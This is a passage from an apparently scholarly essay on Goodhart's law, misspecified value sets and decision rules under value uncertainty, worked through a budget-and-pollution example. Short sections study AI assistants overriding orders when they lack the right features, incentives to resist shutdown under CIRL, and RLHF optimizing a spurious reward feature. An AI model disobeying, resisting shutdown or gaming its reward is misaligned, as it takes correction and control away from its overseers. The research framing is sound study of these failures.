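Neth also thinks that compactness is the wrong condition. The theorem describes what would happen if floors were low, and they may not be, so the condition is too weak in that respect. It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. For example, passing x + y through an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1 leaves the ranking of all states unchanged, so optimizing a proxy that ignores y leads to the same mistake as before, even though the problem is no longer compact.

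Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every best feasible state, some unmentioned attribute is above its floor. If this holds, maximizing the proxy cannot lead to a best state. Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. If both hold, maximizing the proxy leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimized anything.

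In the growing-budget example, the best state has a total of 10. Cleanliness stays above its floor in that state only if the budget B exceeds 10, which is when Minimal Balance holds. If the starting point is an unspent budget, Actual Balance holds when B exceeds 20. When B is between 10 and 20, the optimizer does some good but goes too far.

Neth measures the damage both as a loss from the best feasible state and as a loss from the status quo. With a budget of B = 20, these losses are 5 and 0, and at B = 40 they are 45 and 40. The first loss is also the most it would be worth giving up to learn the endorsed values and maximize them directly. That is nothing at B = 10 and more than the whole budget at B = 40.

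Neth's results describe where optimization ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. The timing matters a lot to someone who can stop the process, because true value may rise for a long time first.

### Does uncertainty about values beat Goodhart's law?

All of this assumes that something is missing from every member of the set. A designer might hope to avoid that by admitting uncertainty about everything that could matter. Two alignment researchers, Abram Demski and Stuart Armstrong, discussed whether this works, mostly with averaging in mind rather than maximin.

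Demski (2019) observes in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a weighted average of value functions that are each somewhat wrong is also somewhat wrong. The average may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimization before it fails, but there is no obvious reason why it should fail less badly. Averaging gives only a weak incentive to hedge, because moderate gains under many functions can outweigh a terrible result under one.

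Nor is it enough for the true function to be in the mixture. Demski suggests as a first estimate that it needs a weight above one half to be sure of any consideration. To see why, rescale every function to run from 0 to 1 over the attainable options, and give the true one weight p. The option it ranks highest scores at least p in the average. An option to which it gives the score t scores at most pt + (1 − p). The optimizer can therefore choose that option only if

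t ≥ 2 − 1/p.

This guarantees 0.89 at p = 0.9 and 0.67 at p = 0.75, but nothing at p = 0.5.

In a comment on the post, Armstrong replied that the estimate is right only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If the function falls steeply when some key variable runs out, an optimizer that takes this into account will keep that variable from running out. He had worked through an example in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018). An agent has 1,000 units to invest, and investing x in a variable raises it to √x. People care about 5 known variables and 100 of another 1,000, but the agent does not know which 100. Maximizing the average of the 5 known variables raises each to about 14 and leaves the other 1,000 at zero.

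Maximizing the expected average of all 105 variables does better. If all are equally easy to raise, each known variable receives about 67 units and each candidate about 0.67. But Armstrong makes some candidates "stiff", meaning 40 times as hard to raise, and the agent leaves those barely above zero. He then changes the objective to the lowest of the 105 variables, to express the idea that losing any one of them would ruin the rest. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that people care about at least one is over 98%, so the agent raises everything on the list to nearly the same level. That level is only about 0.62, compared with 14, but nothing people care about ends up near zero.

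The budget problem shows where each of them is right. Let s again be total spending. We add one member that includes the side effect, either the endorsed function itself or s − 0.02s², which has the right form but underestimates the harm. For averaging, we give the new member weight 0.1 and split the rest equally between u1 and u2.

| Rule and added member | Total spent, B = 40 | Endorsed value | Total spent, B = 1,000 | Endorsed value |
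|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin, none | 40 | −40 | 1,000 | −49,000 |
| Maximin, s − 0.02s² | 25 | −6.25 | 25 | −6.25 |
| Maximin, endorsed function | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Averaging, s − 0.02s² | 40 | −40 | 250 | −2,875 |
| Averaging, endorsed function | 40 | −40 | 100 | −400 |

Armstrong is right that including the variable with its curvature limits the loss. If any member of the set includes both, spending stops at some point however large the budget, even if that member has the strength of the effect wrong. Demski is right that under averaging, spending can stop far too late even when the mixture includes the endorsed function. In this example, averaging does at least as well as spending nothing, whatever the budget, only if the endorsed function has a weight of at least one half. Maximin needs no weight for that function, though Armstrong (2021) argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism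 versus Goodhart* that anyone with a good reason to take a minimum should build that reason into an average instead.

In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Armstrong defends averaging on the conditions that the candidates include the ideal function with no penalty on its probability, that all the functions are on a common scale, and that they include any diminishing returns. Under those conditions he accepts even the all-or-nothing choices that averaging makes between linear functions. If two such functions compete for the same resource and each is equally likely to turn out the favourite, each has the same expected value under a policy of backing the favourite as under a compromise. He also explains that the conditions may fail because simple functions tend to get higher probabilities and the ideal one is probably not simple. He calls its complete absence from the candidates probably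 the most important problem in the area. In the model with 1,005 variables, someone had to list the variables and know that more of each was better.

Listing every variable is not enough either. Cross and colleagues study proxies that increase with everything people care about and differ from the human function only in how they trade these things off. Optimizing such a proxy always leads to the frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. But if any point on the frontier is terrible by human standards, some proxy of this kind has its maximum there. In their example, an agent running a restaurant values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but still gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Diminishing returns protect people from this only if the functions in the set represent them roughly correctly.

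Armstrong gave another answer to the objection that the true function may be missing from the set. His research defines people's preferences as the output of a procedure that starts from their partial preferences, so the correct function is among the candidates by definition. This guarantees realizability for the procedure's output, but it doesn't establish whether people would endorse that output.

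### Errors that all members share

If the endorsed values are a mixture of the set's members, maximin removes extremal Goodhart in the sense that the outcome is worth at least v however far the optimizer can reach, though a better outcome may have been available. If the endorsed values lie outside the set, the worst score across the members is just another proxy that a strong optimizer exploits. It looks for options that every member scores highly. Some of these are good, but every member overrates others, and a longer reach brings in more of both. This failure requires all the members to be wrong in the same direction, whereas one function's error is enough when that function is optimized alone.

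How much safer that is depends on whether the members' errors are independent. Demski suggested in the discussion with Armstrong that candidate functions tend to agree because they all generalize from the same data, which should make it harder to satisfy most of them while completely failing one. But functions learned from the same data are also likely to leave out the same things. u1 and u2 value divisions of the money differently, but both leave out the pollution.

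## Testing whether the endorsed values lie outside the set

A designer can find an omission like the pollution only through people's reactions. People score plans, choose between them, correct a machine or simply act, and the designer can compare this feedback with the feedback that each member of the set predicts. The comparison requires a model of the person, which is an assumption about how values turn into feedback. Suppose for now that people who judge a plan report its endorsed value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

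### Three checks

The simplest check is whether any member of the set fits the feedback. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example with two features and three actions, whose feature values are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights on the features make the middle action the single best one, so a careful person who picks it probably cares about something other than these two features. In the budget problem, someone who has 40 and deliberately spends 10 makes a choice that no mixture of u1 and u2 ranks first. One such choice would prove that the person's values lie outside the set if people never made mistakes. Because they do, the designer has to calculate how probable the whole record of feedback is under the best-fitting member, and compare that with its probability under a more flexible model that does not depend on the set.

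A poor fit shows that either the members or the model of the person is wrong, but not which. Someone who leaves 2 of a budget of 10 unspent may want a reserve, or may have thought the budget was 8. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this kind of mistake about which options a person had. A poor fit can also go unnoticed. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses people's preferences to cut away parts of a space of reward functions, and allows for some false answers. It assumes that the space contains the person's own reward function. If it doesn't, true answers can contradict every remaining function and so look false.

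If some member fits tolerably, the designer should subtract its predictions from the feedback and see whether the remaining errors follow a pattern. Pure noise averages out to zero at every level of spending. In the growing-budget example, the errors average −0.05 at a total of 1, −0.2 at 2 and −0.8 at 4, which suggests that they depend on total spending. The designer can then justify adding a member that accounts for the pattern, but not trusting its formula far beyond the data, because many curves that agree up to a total of 4 differ at 40. The designer should also confirm the pattern on fresh feedback, since about one in twenty irrelevant variables will seem to matter at the usual threshold of two standard errors.

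The most direct check is to run the optimizer without acting on the result, and show people the plans that every member scores highly. With a budget of 40, the maximin plan scores 40 under every member but is worth −40 to people. This gap of 80 is much larger than the noise of 1, so one informed judgement is enough. Every mixture of the members also gives the plan 40, so if people reject it, no compromise among the members would have helped. The designer should then drop the plan, add a member that reflects the objection and repeat the check, because the next plan may exploit a different omission.

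An evaluator's acceptance is weaker evidence, because people judge only what they notice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives the example of an evaluator who misses a security vulnerability while reading code. Two different reward functions can then predict the same feedback. The designer can sometimes still infer the evaluator's values, but only by knowing what the evaluator believed about the code.

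### How much feedback it takes

Most feedback comes from ordinary decisions, where an omission has little effect. If nobody has yet spent more than 1, the pollution has lowered the value of a plan by at most 0.05, but at a budget of 40 the same omission lowers the value of the plan by 80. The average of n judgements has a standard error of 1/√n, so it takes 1,600 judgements for 0.05 to equal two standard errors. About half of all samples of that size would still fall below that threshold, and a four-in-five chance of passing it requires about 3,100 judgements.

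Those figures are for the most favourable test, in which every judgement concerns a total of exactly 1. If the totals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the designer needs 8,000 judgements. If the set also allows the weights on a and b to add up to something other than 2, the designer needs 128,000, because a member with slightly lower weights accounts for most of the effect. That member is hardly any better at a total of 40.

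Slightly larger trials help far more than additional small ones. Because the harm grows with the square of spending, the designer learns as much from 100 judgements at a total of 2, or seven at a total of 4, as from 1,600 at a total of 1. The endorsed value is still rising at totals of 2 and 4. This all relies on the harm growing smoothly. If the harm began only above a total of 30, feedback on smaller totals would never reveal it.

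Rare cases similarly increase the number of questions the designer has to ask. A working paper, *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), considers two possible worlds whose rewards differ only on a small share of cases. If each answer on those cases is right with probability 1/2 + ε, the majority of T answers is wrong with probability at most exp(−2Tε²). With ε = 0.1, about 150 answers bring this bound down to 5%. If only one case in a hundred is among those where the rewards differ, the designer needs about 15,000 randomly chosen questions to collect those answers.

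A function that predicts accurately can still be unsafe to optimize. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature that people happened to reward in the training data, so optimization favours outputs with more of either. The paper constructs a case in which reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's ratings, lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

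### Which way the values depart

A designer may be sure that the endorsed values differ from the members of the set outside the range of the data, but not know in which direction. Armstrong's *The reverse Goodhart problem* takes a proxy U and a true goal V that agree in familiar circumstances, and defines a mirror-image goal, 2U − V. U tracks both goals equally well, because its errors relative to them are the same size with opposite signs. But where strong optimization of U makes V fall, it makes the mirror image rise more than twice as fast as U. In the budget example, U is total spending s, and the mirror image of the endorsed value is s + 0.05s².

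| Total spent | Endorsed value | Proxy | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 40 | −40 | 40 | 120 |

So a designer who knows only how closely the proxy has tracked people's values up to a total of 1 cannot tell whether a budget of 40 would be ruinous or much better than promised. Separating the two goals by two standard errors takes 400 judgements at a total of 1.

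Commenters objected that the mirror image is contrived. If U is GDP and V is human flourishing, the mirror image is "twice GDP minus human flourishing", which keeps tracking GDP only because GDP is part of its definition. One commenter proposed that a correlation in familiar cases is no reason to expect one elsewhere, so people should assume it will break unless they have an independent reason to think it will last. Armstrong replied that, given U, V and its mirror image are about equally hard to define, so people who expect harm must be relying on something they know about human values in particular.

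That seems right, and part of what they know is that good things compete for resources, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Evidence of such competition is a better reason for caution than any correlation. The departure is sometimes welcome, as in Armstrong's example of someone who cares about total welfare but maximizes the welfare of the worst-off person. It is also welcome under maximin when the endorsed values are a mixture of the set's members.

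### When the model of the person is wrong

People are forgetful, impatient and inconsistent, and a wrong model of how they act can make a set seem to lack their values when it contains them, or seem to contain them when it doesn't. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. The standard methods assume that a person always takes the best action, or takes better actions with higher probability.

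In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate worked out when a learner with the wrong model of a person still infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one. The distance depends on how the two functions rank all possible ways of behaving. It is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.5 for unrelated ones. They prove that if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, which expresses how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, however small the mistake.

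Their example is a traveller who can go straight to a destination or stop on the way. Any reward function can be altered by adding 990 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for going on from there. With a discount factor of 0.99 the two changes cancel, so for a learner that assumes 0.99, the original and altered functions explain anything the traveller does equally well. If the traveller's factor is really 0.98, the altered function makes stopping worth an extra 10, which may reverse the choice. If the learner's assumed factor is closer to the true one, larger changes to the rewards have the same effect.

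A wrong model of the environment is just as damaging. Suppose that on a slippery grid, a step to the right goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome, and another gives −1 for the straight step and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so behaviour on the slippery grid cannot distinguish them. But on a dry grid, where the step always goes straight, the first gives 1 and the second gives −1.

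Some modelling mistakes are harmless. Skalse and Abate show that a learner can assume the wrong amount of noise in people's choices and still infer the right ranking. The standard noisy models also work when a person behaves exactly as the model would predict for a nearby reward function. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in this case the learned reward carries over to new environments as well as the demonstrator does, apart from the usual estimation error.

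The negative theorems describe the worst case, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. Restricting the candidates could remove such pairs, but Skalse and Abate point out that the restricted set would still have to contain the true function, and whether it does is what the designer set out to test. Learning the reward and the model of the person together does not solve the problem either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner which prefers simple combinations of the two always has degenerate solutions available. They also cite more encouraging experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which better models of people reduced the error.

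A wrong model can still fit behaviour well. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) observes that when drivers have limited attention, a method that assumes unlimited attention may still find a sensible reward function that reproduces their behaviour. For example, the method can explain driving over ice by adding a bonus for ice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this behavioural misspecification, meaning that the inferred reward is well defined but may not be the person's actual reward.

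More data of the same kind does not help. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) infers rewards from the choices of someone who is still learning which option gives the highest reward. If the model of those choices is wrong, an error remains in the inferred rewards even when the exact probability of every choice is known. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) shows that, for any given model of the feedback, the worst-case error cannot fall below a certain level, even with unlimited data. It recommends collecting an additional kind of feedback, though none may be available.

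### Assistants that cannot represent what people want

Such errors matter more when an assistant may act on its inferences instead of its instructions. In one of the first studies, from 2017, Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that receives orders, estimates what the person wants and does whatever is best by that estimate. With a correct model, it outperforms a robot that always obeys, because it corrects the person's mistakes. If its model leaves out features that the person cares about, it disobeys too often. For example, if there are ten actions and the model has a single feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so the robot would override an order to take any of the other eight. Irrelevant extra features make it obey more, which Milli and colleagues consider the safer error.

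They also derived a test from this. A robot that uses the weights under which the orders are most probable should follow nearly any first order. If its calculation favors disobeying the first order, the robot is probably missing features and should default to obeying.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what this means for shutdown. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an assistant pursues a person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant has a reason to accept shutdown as long as the command is informative about what is valuable. Carey constructed cases in which an error in the reward parameters removes that reason, and argued for systems whose shutdown depends on less, for example on only one small verified module.

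Later work has made the conditions explicit. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL assistant meets the paper's standard for accepting shutdown under four conditions, including that the assistant knows what the person observes and that the person never requests shutdown needlessly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a negative result for agents that simply maximize expected reward, in a setting where shutdown gives a reward of zero forever and even catastrophic states give more than zero. Maximin doesn't help if every member of the set makes the mistake of rewarding catastrophic states more than shutdown, because the worst case of carrying on is then also above zero.

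### Letting caution follow the fit

An agent could also adjust its caution as it goes, and worry more when its models explain the record badly. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, analyses an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and observes an outcome. It has a list of models of how outcomes depend on actions and updates their weights by Bayes' rule, but it fears that none of them is right. After t observations, its measure of misfit is the log-likelihood ratio

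LLR = log(L* / L),

where L is the highest likelihood that any listed model gives the record, and L* is the highest likelihood under a much broader class of models. Its level of concern is

λ = LLR / (ct),

where c is a fixed positive number. The agent judges each action by its worst expected utility under distributions near each model, and a higher λ makes it take more distant distributions seriously.

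Lanzani's simplest example is a bettor who can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the chance of heads is 90% in one of the bettor's two models and 40% in the other. The 40% model fits better, so a bettor who isn't concerned that both models may be wrong ends up betting on tails and losing an average of 0.2 per toss. If the bettor does have this concern, λ approaches about 0.08/c, and the formula implies that the bettor eventually stays out if c is below 0.2.

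With a suitable c, dividing by t brings the agent's long-run average payoff close to what it could guarantee against any outcome, and close to the best possible if one of its models is very nearly right. This holds under certain conditions, chiefly that the same model fits best whatever the agent does. Lanzani shows that in some problems no rule can achieve both properties if the agent's concern grows faster or slower than LLR/t. The different rules also lead to different long-run behaviour, if behaviour settles at all.

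| Situation | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| A model is exactly right about the chosen action | Concern disappears, and the agent maximizes expected utility |
| Models are wrong, concern grows more slowly than LLR/t | The agent acts as if the best-fitting models were true |
| Models are wrong, concern is proportional to LLR/t | The agent keeps a moderate caution that depends on the remaining misfit |
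| Models are wrong, concern grows faster than LLR/t | The agent applies maximin to all distributions over outcomes that its models treat as possible |

Behaviour may instead cycle. Lanzani describes a central bank that chooses between a conservative and an aggressive monetary policy, using models that don't account for the aggressive policy making inflation more variable. Under the conservative policy the models fit well, so the bank becomes less concerned about its models and the aggressive policy starts to look better. Once the bank adopts it, the fit worsens, concern rises and the bank returns to the conservative policy. If c is small enough, the bank can never settle on either policy.

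When a designer applies this rule to values, people's feedback takes the place of the outcomes, and a good fit on ordinary cases can reduce the agent's caution too soon. With noise of 1, the expected misfit per judgement is half the squared error, which is 0.00125 at a total of 1. After a million such judgements, LLR is about 1,250, which is overwhelming evidence that the members are wrong. Yet λ is still only 0.00125/c, because it reflects how badly the members fit the decisions in the record. The designer needs to know how badly they would fit at a total of 40, where the misfit is 3,200 per judgement. A rule that divides by √t would respond to the accumulating evidence, but it would eventually make the agent extremely cautious over any flaw, however trivial.

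Lanzani's guarantees also concern long-run averages, which a single disaster does not affect. The central bank can go back to its conservative policy, but a planner who has spent all 40 may not be able to clean the river.

Some mistakes never show up in the record. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that relies on one model and switches to a rival once the rival fits the data better by a set factor. A wrong model can persist forever, even against the true one, if it correctly predicts the outcomes of the actions it leads the agent to take and the agent starts with enough confidence in the parameter values behind those predictions. With a switching factor of 20, enough confidence means a prior probability above 5% on those values. Something similar happens in the budget set with u3 = −a − b. Maximin leaves the budget unspent, and every member of the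 set correctly predicts that people will score this at zero, so people never give the feedback that would count against u3.

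## Deciding how much influence implausible members should have

If no feedback can count against a member like u3, the decision rule has to limit that member's influence. The rules are easy to compare in a smaller example with two options and an admissible value set of three members, X, Y and Z. People find X and Y about equally plausible, and almost nobody believes Z.

| Option | Score under X | Score under Y | Score under Z |
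|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 1 |

Maximin picks B because B's worst case is 1 and A's is 0. This choice gives up 40 under each of the plausible members, X and Y, to gain 1 under Z. Maximin would pick B however large that loss was, even if A scored a million under X and Y.

Averaging does better here. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, A scores 99 and B scores 59.4. But an implausible member can still determine the choice if its scores are large enough. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One contains a collapsed person, and the other, behind a closed door, has an even chance of containing four people. A utilitarian theory scores entering the closed room −1 and the open one −2. A deontological theory treats leaving someone in visible danger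 as nearly unforgivable, and scores the closed room −10,000 and the open one −1,000. Even if the robot gives the deontological theory a credence of only 0.01, the averages are −100.99 for the closed room and −11.98 for the open one, so the robot follows that theory and enters the open room.

Szabo and colleagues call a rule fanatical if, for any starting set of theories and options, adding theories with little total credence could determine the ranking even if all the other theories disagree. They prove that averaging and maximin are both fanatical, however small that total credence is. Averaging responds to extreme scores in either direction, while maximin responds only to low ones.

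### Regret and the choice of units

Regret is how far a choice falls short of a stated benchmark, here the best option under a given member. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret under any member is smallest. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) applies this rule when a system has only partly worked out a person's utility function, and has an adversary choose the function from those still possible. People sometimes confuse the rule with maximin, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), although the two agree only in special cases.

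They disagree about A and B. Option A has a regret of 0 under X and Y and 1 under Z, while option B has a regret of 40 under X and Y and 0 under Z. A's largest regret is 1 and B's is 40, so minimax regret picks A.

Regret also solves the baseline problem that maximin has with values. Adding 70 to both of Z's scores would change maximin's choice to A but leave every regret unchanged, because the best score under Z would also rise by 70.

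The units still matter. If we multiply Z's scores by 100, B scores 100 under Z and A still scores 0. A's largest regret is now 100, against 40 for B, so minimax regret picks B, as it would for any factor above 40. The rescaling doesn't change how Z ranks the options or how plausible anyone finds it.

A designer could easily make this change without noticing. A natural way to put the members on a common scale is to give the best option under each a score of 100, which leaves X and Y as they are and multiplies Z by 100. Another is to stretch each member's scores to run from 0 to 100, which produces a tie between A and B. Averaging has the same weakness, although in this example it takes a factor of 3,960 to change the choice. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) compares the problem to measuring one theory in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", and expresses doubt that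 theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology have a common scale.

Under minimax regret, the choice can also depend on options that nobody would choose, a problem that *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes as very widespread. Suppose we add an option C that scores 0, 0 and 50 under X, Y and Z, in the original units. The largest regrets are then 50 for A, 49 for B and 100 for C, so the rule switches from A to B because C is available. The further a strong optimizer searches, the more likely it is to find a bizarre option that scores highly under Z, and each such option increases Z's influence over the choice between ordinary ones.

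Comparing options in pairs doesn't help, because choosing the one with the smaller largest regret can produce a cycle. For example, three options might score (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2) under the three members. In pairwise comparisons, the first option has a smaller largest regret than the second, the second has a smaller one than the third, and the third has a smaller one than the first.

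A designer can reduce the influence of implausible members by giving their regrets less weight. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) develops such a rule for sets of probabilities. If X and Y have weight 1 and Z has weight 0.02, someone would have to multiply Z's scores by more than 2,000 to change the choice from A to B, compared with 40 without the weights.

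### Armstrong's case against the minimum

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argues that maximizing a minimum can lose an unlimited amount of value. In his model, some variables are ordinary goods, whose value is proportional to their quantity. Others may be necessary, like the existence of conscious minds. If any necessary variable fails, the ordinary goods become worthless. The agent knows how many of the possibly necessary variables really are necessary, but not which.

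Suppose there are 1,000 units of ordinary goods and 1,000 candidates for the one necessary variable, and one candidate has failed. The chance that it was the necessary one is one in a thousand, so the average value is 999. The minimum is zero, because under one member of the set the failed variable was the necessary one. Someone offers a repair that has a one-in-a-million chance of working, in exchange for all but one unit of the ordinary goods. An agent that maximizes the expected minimum would accept, even if it had to give up a billion units, because the repair raises its score from zero to a millionth.

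Armstrong advises building a good reason for a minimum into an average. A designer who fears a particular problem with averaging can do this by asking how bad the problem is and how much they would give up to avoid it, then putting the answer into the value functions. In the example of A and B, A is ahead by 40 under members with a total weight of 0.99, so B has the higher average only if its advantage under Z is worth more than 3,960 in the units of X and Y. Someone who wants the optimizer to choose B should be prepared to defend an advantage that large, or a higher weight for Z.

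I think this is the right demand when the designer has weights worth defending. Demski had already questioned whether a designer would have such weights in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. Maximizing the average is clearly best if the weights express someone's exact uncertainty, but the weights in a real machine would at most be "good enough", and it is hard to say for what. Armstrong says his own argument is not fully proven. He allows that people may be too clever when they try to account for all their preferences, in which case a crude minimum could be safer in practice.

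### When the worst case is the right one to plan for

A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example in which worst-case reasoning is correct. A vehicle must cross ground where an opponent has laid a limited number of landmines, some of them duds. The driver can't predict where the mines are, but knows that the opponent wants the vehicle to hit a live one.

A driver must choose between two roads, one of which has a mine that explodes 80% of the time when driven over. If the driver considers both roads equally likely to be mined, he has no reason to prefer either and might always take the left one. An opponent who learns of this habit will mine the left road, and the chance of an explosion is then 80%. If the driver tosses a coin, the chance is 40% wherever the mine is. To find this strategy, the driver has to work out the worst thing the opponent could do, because the opponent will do it.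 Demski similarly thinks that adversarial cases of Goodhart's law require randomization. He adds that such reasoning is more or less compatible with Bayesianism, so Armstrong could include a model of the opponent in the average. But Armstrong would have to solve the maximin problem first to get the weights in that model.

This reply applies to values if someone can influence which member the optimizer should satisfy, for example by misreporting their values to get a larger share of a budget. But ordinarily nobody chooses what people value in order to frustrate a planner, and without such an opponent, the landmine example doesn't support choosing B.

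Worst-case reasoning can also be right when the world depends on one's choice. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone and leave an open box containing $1,000. If the player assigns a fixed probability to the million being there, taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better. But if the player considers only worlds where the prediction is correct, taking only the closed box yields a million dollars, while taking both yields $1,000. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that infra-Bayesianism basically solves this and similar problems, although critics accuse it of excessive pessimism.

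The same can happen with values. Suppose people who live with A come to endorse Z, while those who live with B go on endorsing X. Then A is worth 0 and B is worth 60. No fixed weights on the members give both figures, but weights that vary with the option would. So a designer who can estimate how each option would change people's values doesn't need to use the worst case. The worst case is more useful to a designer who knows that the values may change but can't estimate how.

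### Charging the adversary for shifting weight

Averaging uses the designer's weights unchanged, while maximin ignores them. A rule between the two starts with those weights and lets an imaginary adversary change them, subject to a penalty that grows with the size of the change. Economists developed this rule for decisions where the probabilities are in doubt. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes the adversary as "Nature", which tries to lower the decision maker's expected utility but faces a larger penalty for probabilities further from the decision maker's best guess.

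Let member i have weight p_i and give an option the score v_i. The adversary replaces the weights p with new weights q. The cost is k times the relative entropy of q from p, which is the sum of q_i log(q_i / p_i) and is zero only if q and p are the same. The option is then worth

min over q of [ Σ q_i v_i + k Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i) ].

To solve this, let S = Σ p_i e^(−v_i/k), and consider the weights

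q*_i = p_i e^(−v_i/k) / S.

These increase the share of members that score the option low. Taking logarithms gives log p_i = log q*_i + v_i/k + log S. If we substitute this into the cost, the terms in v_i cancel, and the expression in brackets becomes

−k log S + k Σ q_i log(q_i / q*_i).

The last sum is the relative entropy of q from q*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q = q*. The adversary therefore chooses q*, and the option is worth

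−k log S = −k log E[exp(−value/k)],

where E is the average under the original weights. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the same formula for uncertain rewards in language-model training.

With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the formula gives these values for A and B.

| k | Value of A | Value of B | Adversary's weight on Z when judging A |
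|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 99 | 59.4 | 1% |
| 20 | 81.9 | 56.7 | 60% |
| 5 | 23.0 | 24.0 | almost 100% |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 1 | almost 100% |

The formula ranks options in the same order as the average of −e^(−u/k). This is the earlier formula connecting averaging with maximin, but with 1/k in place of k, so a large k now brings the ranking close to averaging and a small k brings it close to maximin. The choice switches from A to B when k falls below about 8.8.

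The formula also limits what an option can be worth. Since S is at least as large as any one of its terms, no option is worth more than

v_i + k log(1/p_i)

for any member i. Z has a weight of 0.01, so it caps each option at its own score plus 4.6k. At k = 5, the caps are 23 for A and 24 for B, and they determine the choice. If Z's weight were one in a million, they would be about 69 and 70, and the rule would value A at 69.1 and B at 59.4.

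In the budget problem, maximin allows no spending, while the rule sets a gradual limit. If u3 = −a − b has a weight of 0.01 and the rest is split equally between u1 and u2, the best plan divides spending equally between a and b. Total spending is 2.3k or the whole budget, whichever is smaller. With a budget of 10, the plan spends 2.3 at k = 1 and all 10 at k = 5.

A common shortcut is to subtract the variance divided by 2k from the average. This works well when k is large compared with the differences between scores, but it can badly underestimate the effect of a rare low score. At k = 5, the shortcut gives 89.1 for A, but the exact value is 23.0.

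The penalty k has the same units as the scores. Strzalecki shows that if all utilities are multiplied by a constant, the penalty must be multiplied by the same constant to keep the same preferences. But no adjustment of k makes up for changing only one member's scores. At k = 20, lowering both of Z's scores by 100 switches the choice to B, which has a value of −7.6 against −8.0 for A, although Z still prefers B by 1. The rule therefore depends on each member's baseline, as maximin does. One advantage over minimax regret is that adding an option never changes the value of the others.

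A single k may also not be enough. A member's score for an option is often an average over uncertain facts, and a designer may doubt the probabilities of those facts as well as the weights on the members. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) studies the corresponding problem for an investor who distrusts both two economic forecasts and the weights on them. If each doubt has its own penalty parameter, the rule reduces to the formula above only when the two parameters are equal. Otherwise no single parameter reproduces the investor's choices, because the investor's apparent caution depends on how much of an option's risk comes from disagreement between the forecasts.

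The difference can be large. Suppose A's score of 100 under X and Y is the average of two equally likely scores, 50 and 150. With k = 20, a designer who doubts only the weights on members still values A at 81.9, while one who also doubts, to the same degree, that the two scores are equally likely values it at 59.6.

### Dropping members below a threshold

A simpler approach is to remove every member whose weight is below a threshold and apply maximin to the rest. With a threshold of 0.02, Z is removed and the choice is A, while with a threshold of 0.005, Z stays and the choice is B. The designer doesn't need exact weights, only to know whether each one is below the threshold, but a small error near the threshold can reverse the choice.

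With a threshold, the result also depends on how the designer lists the members. A view with a weight of 0.03 is above the threshold of 0.02, but if the designer lists it as three slightly different versions with weights of 0.01 each, all three are removed. The entropic formula gives almost the same value either way, because three members with nearly equal scores add nearly the same amount to S as one member with their combined weight.

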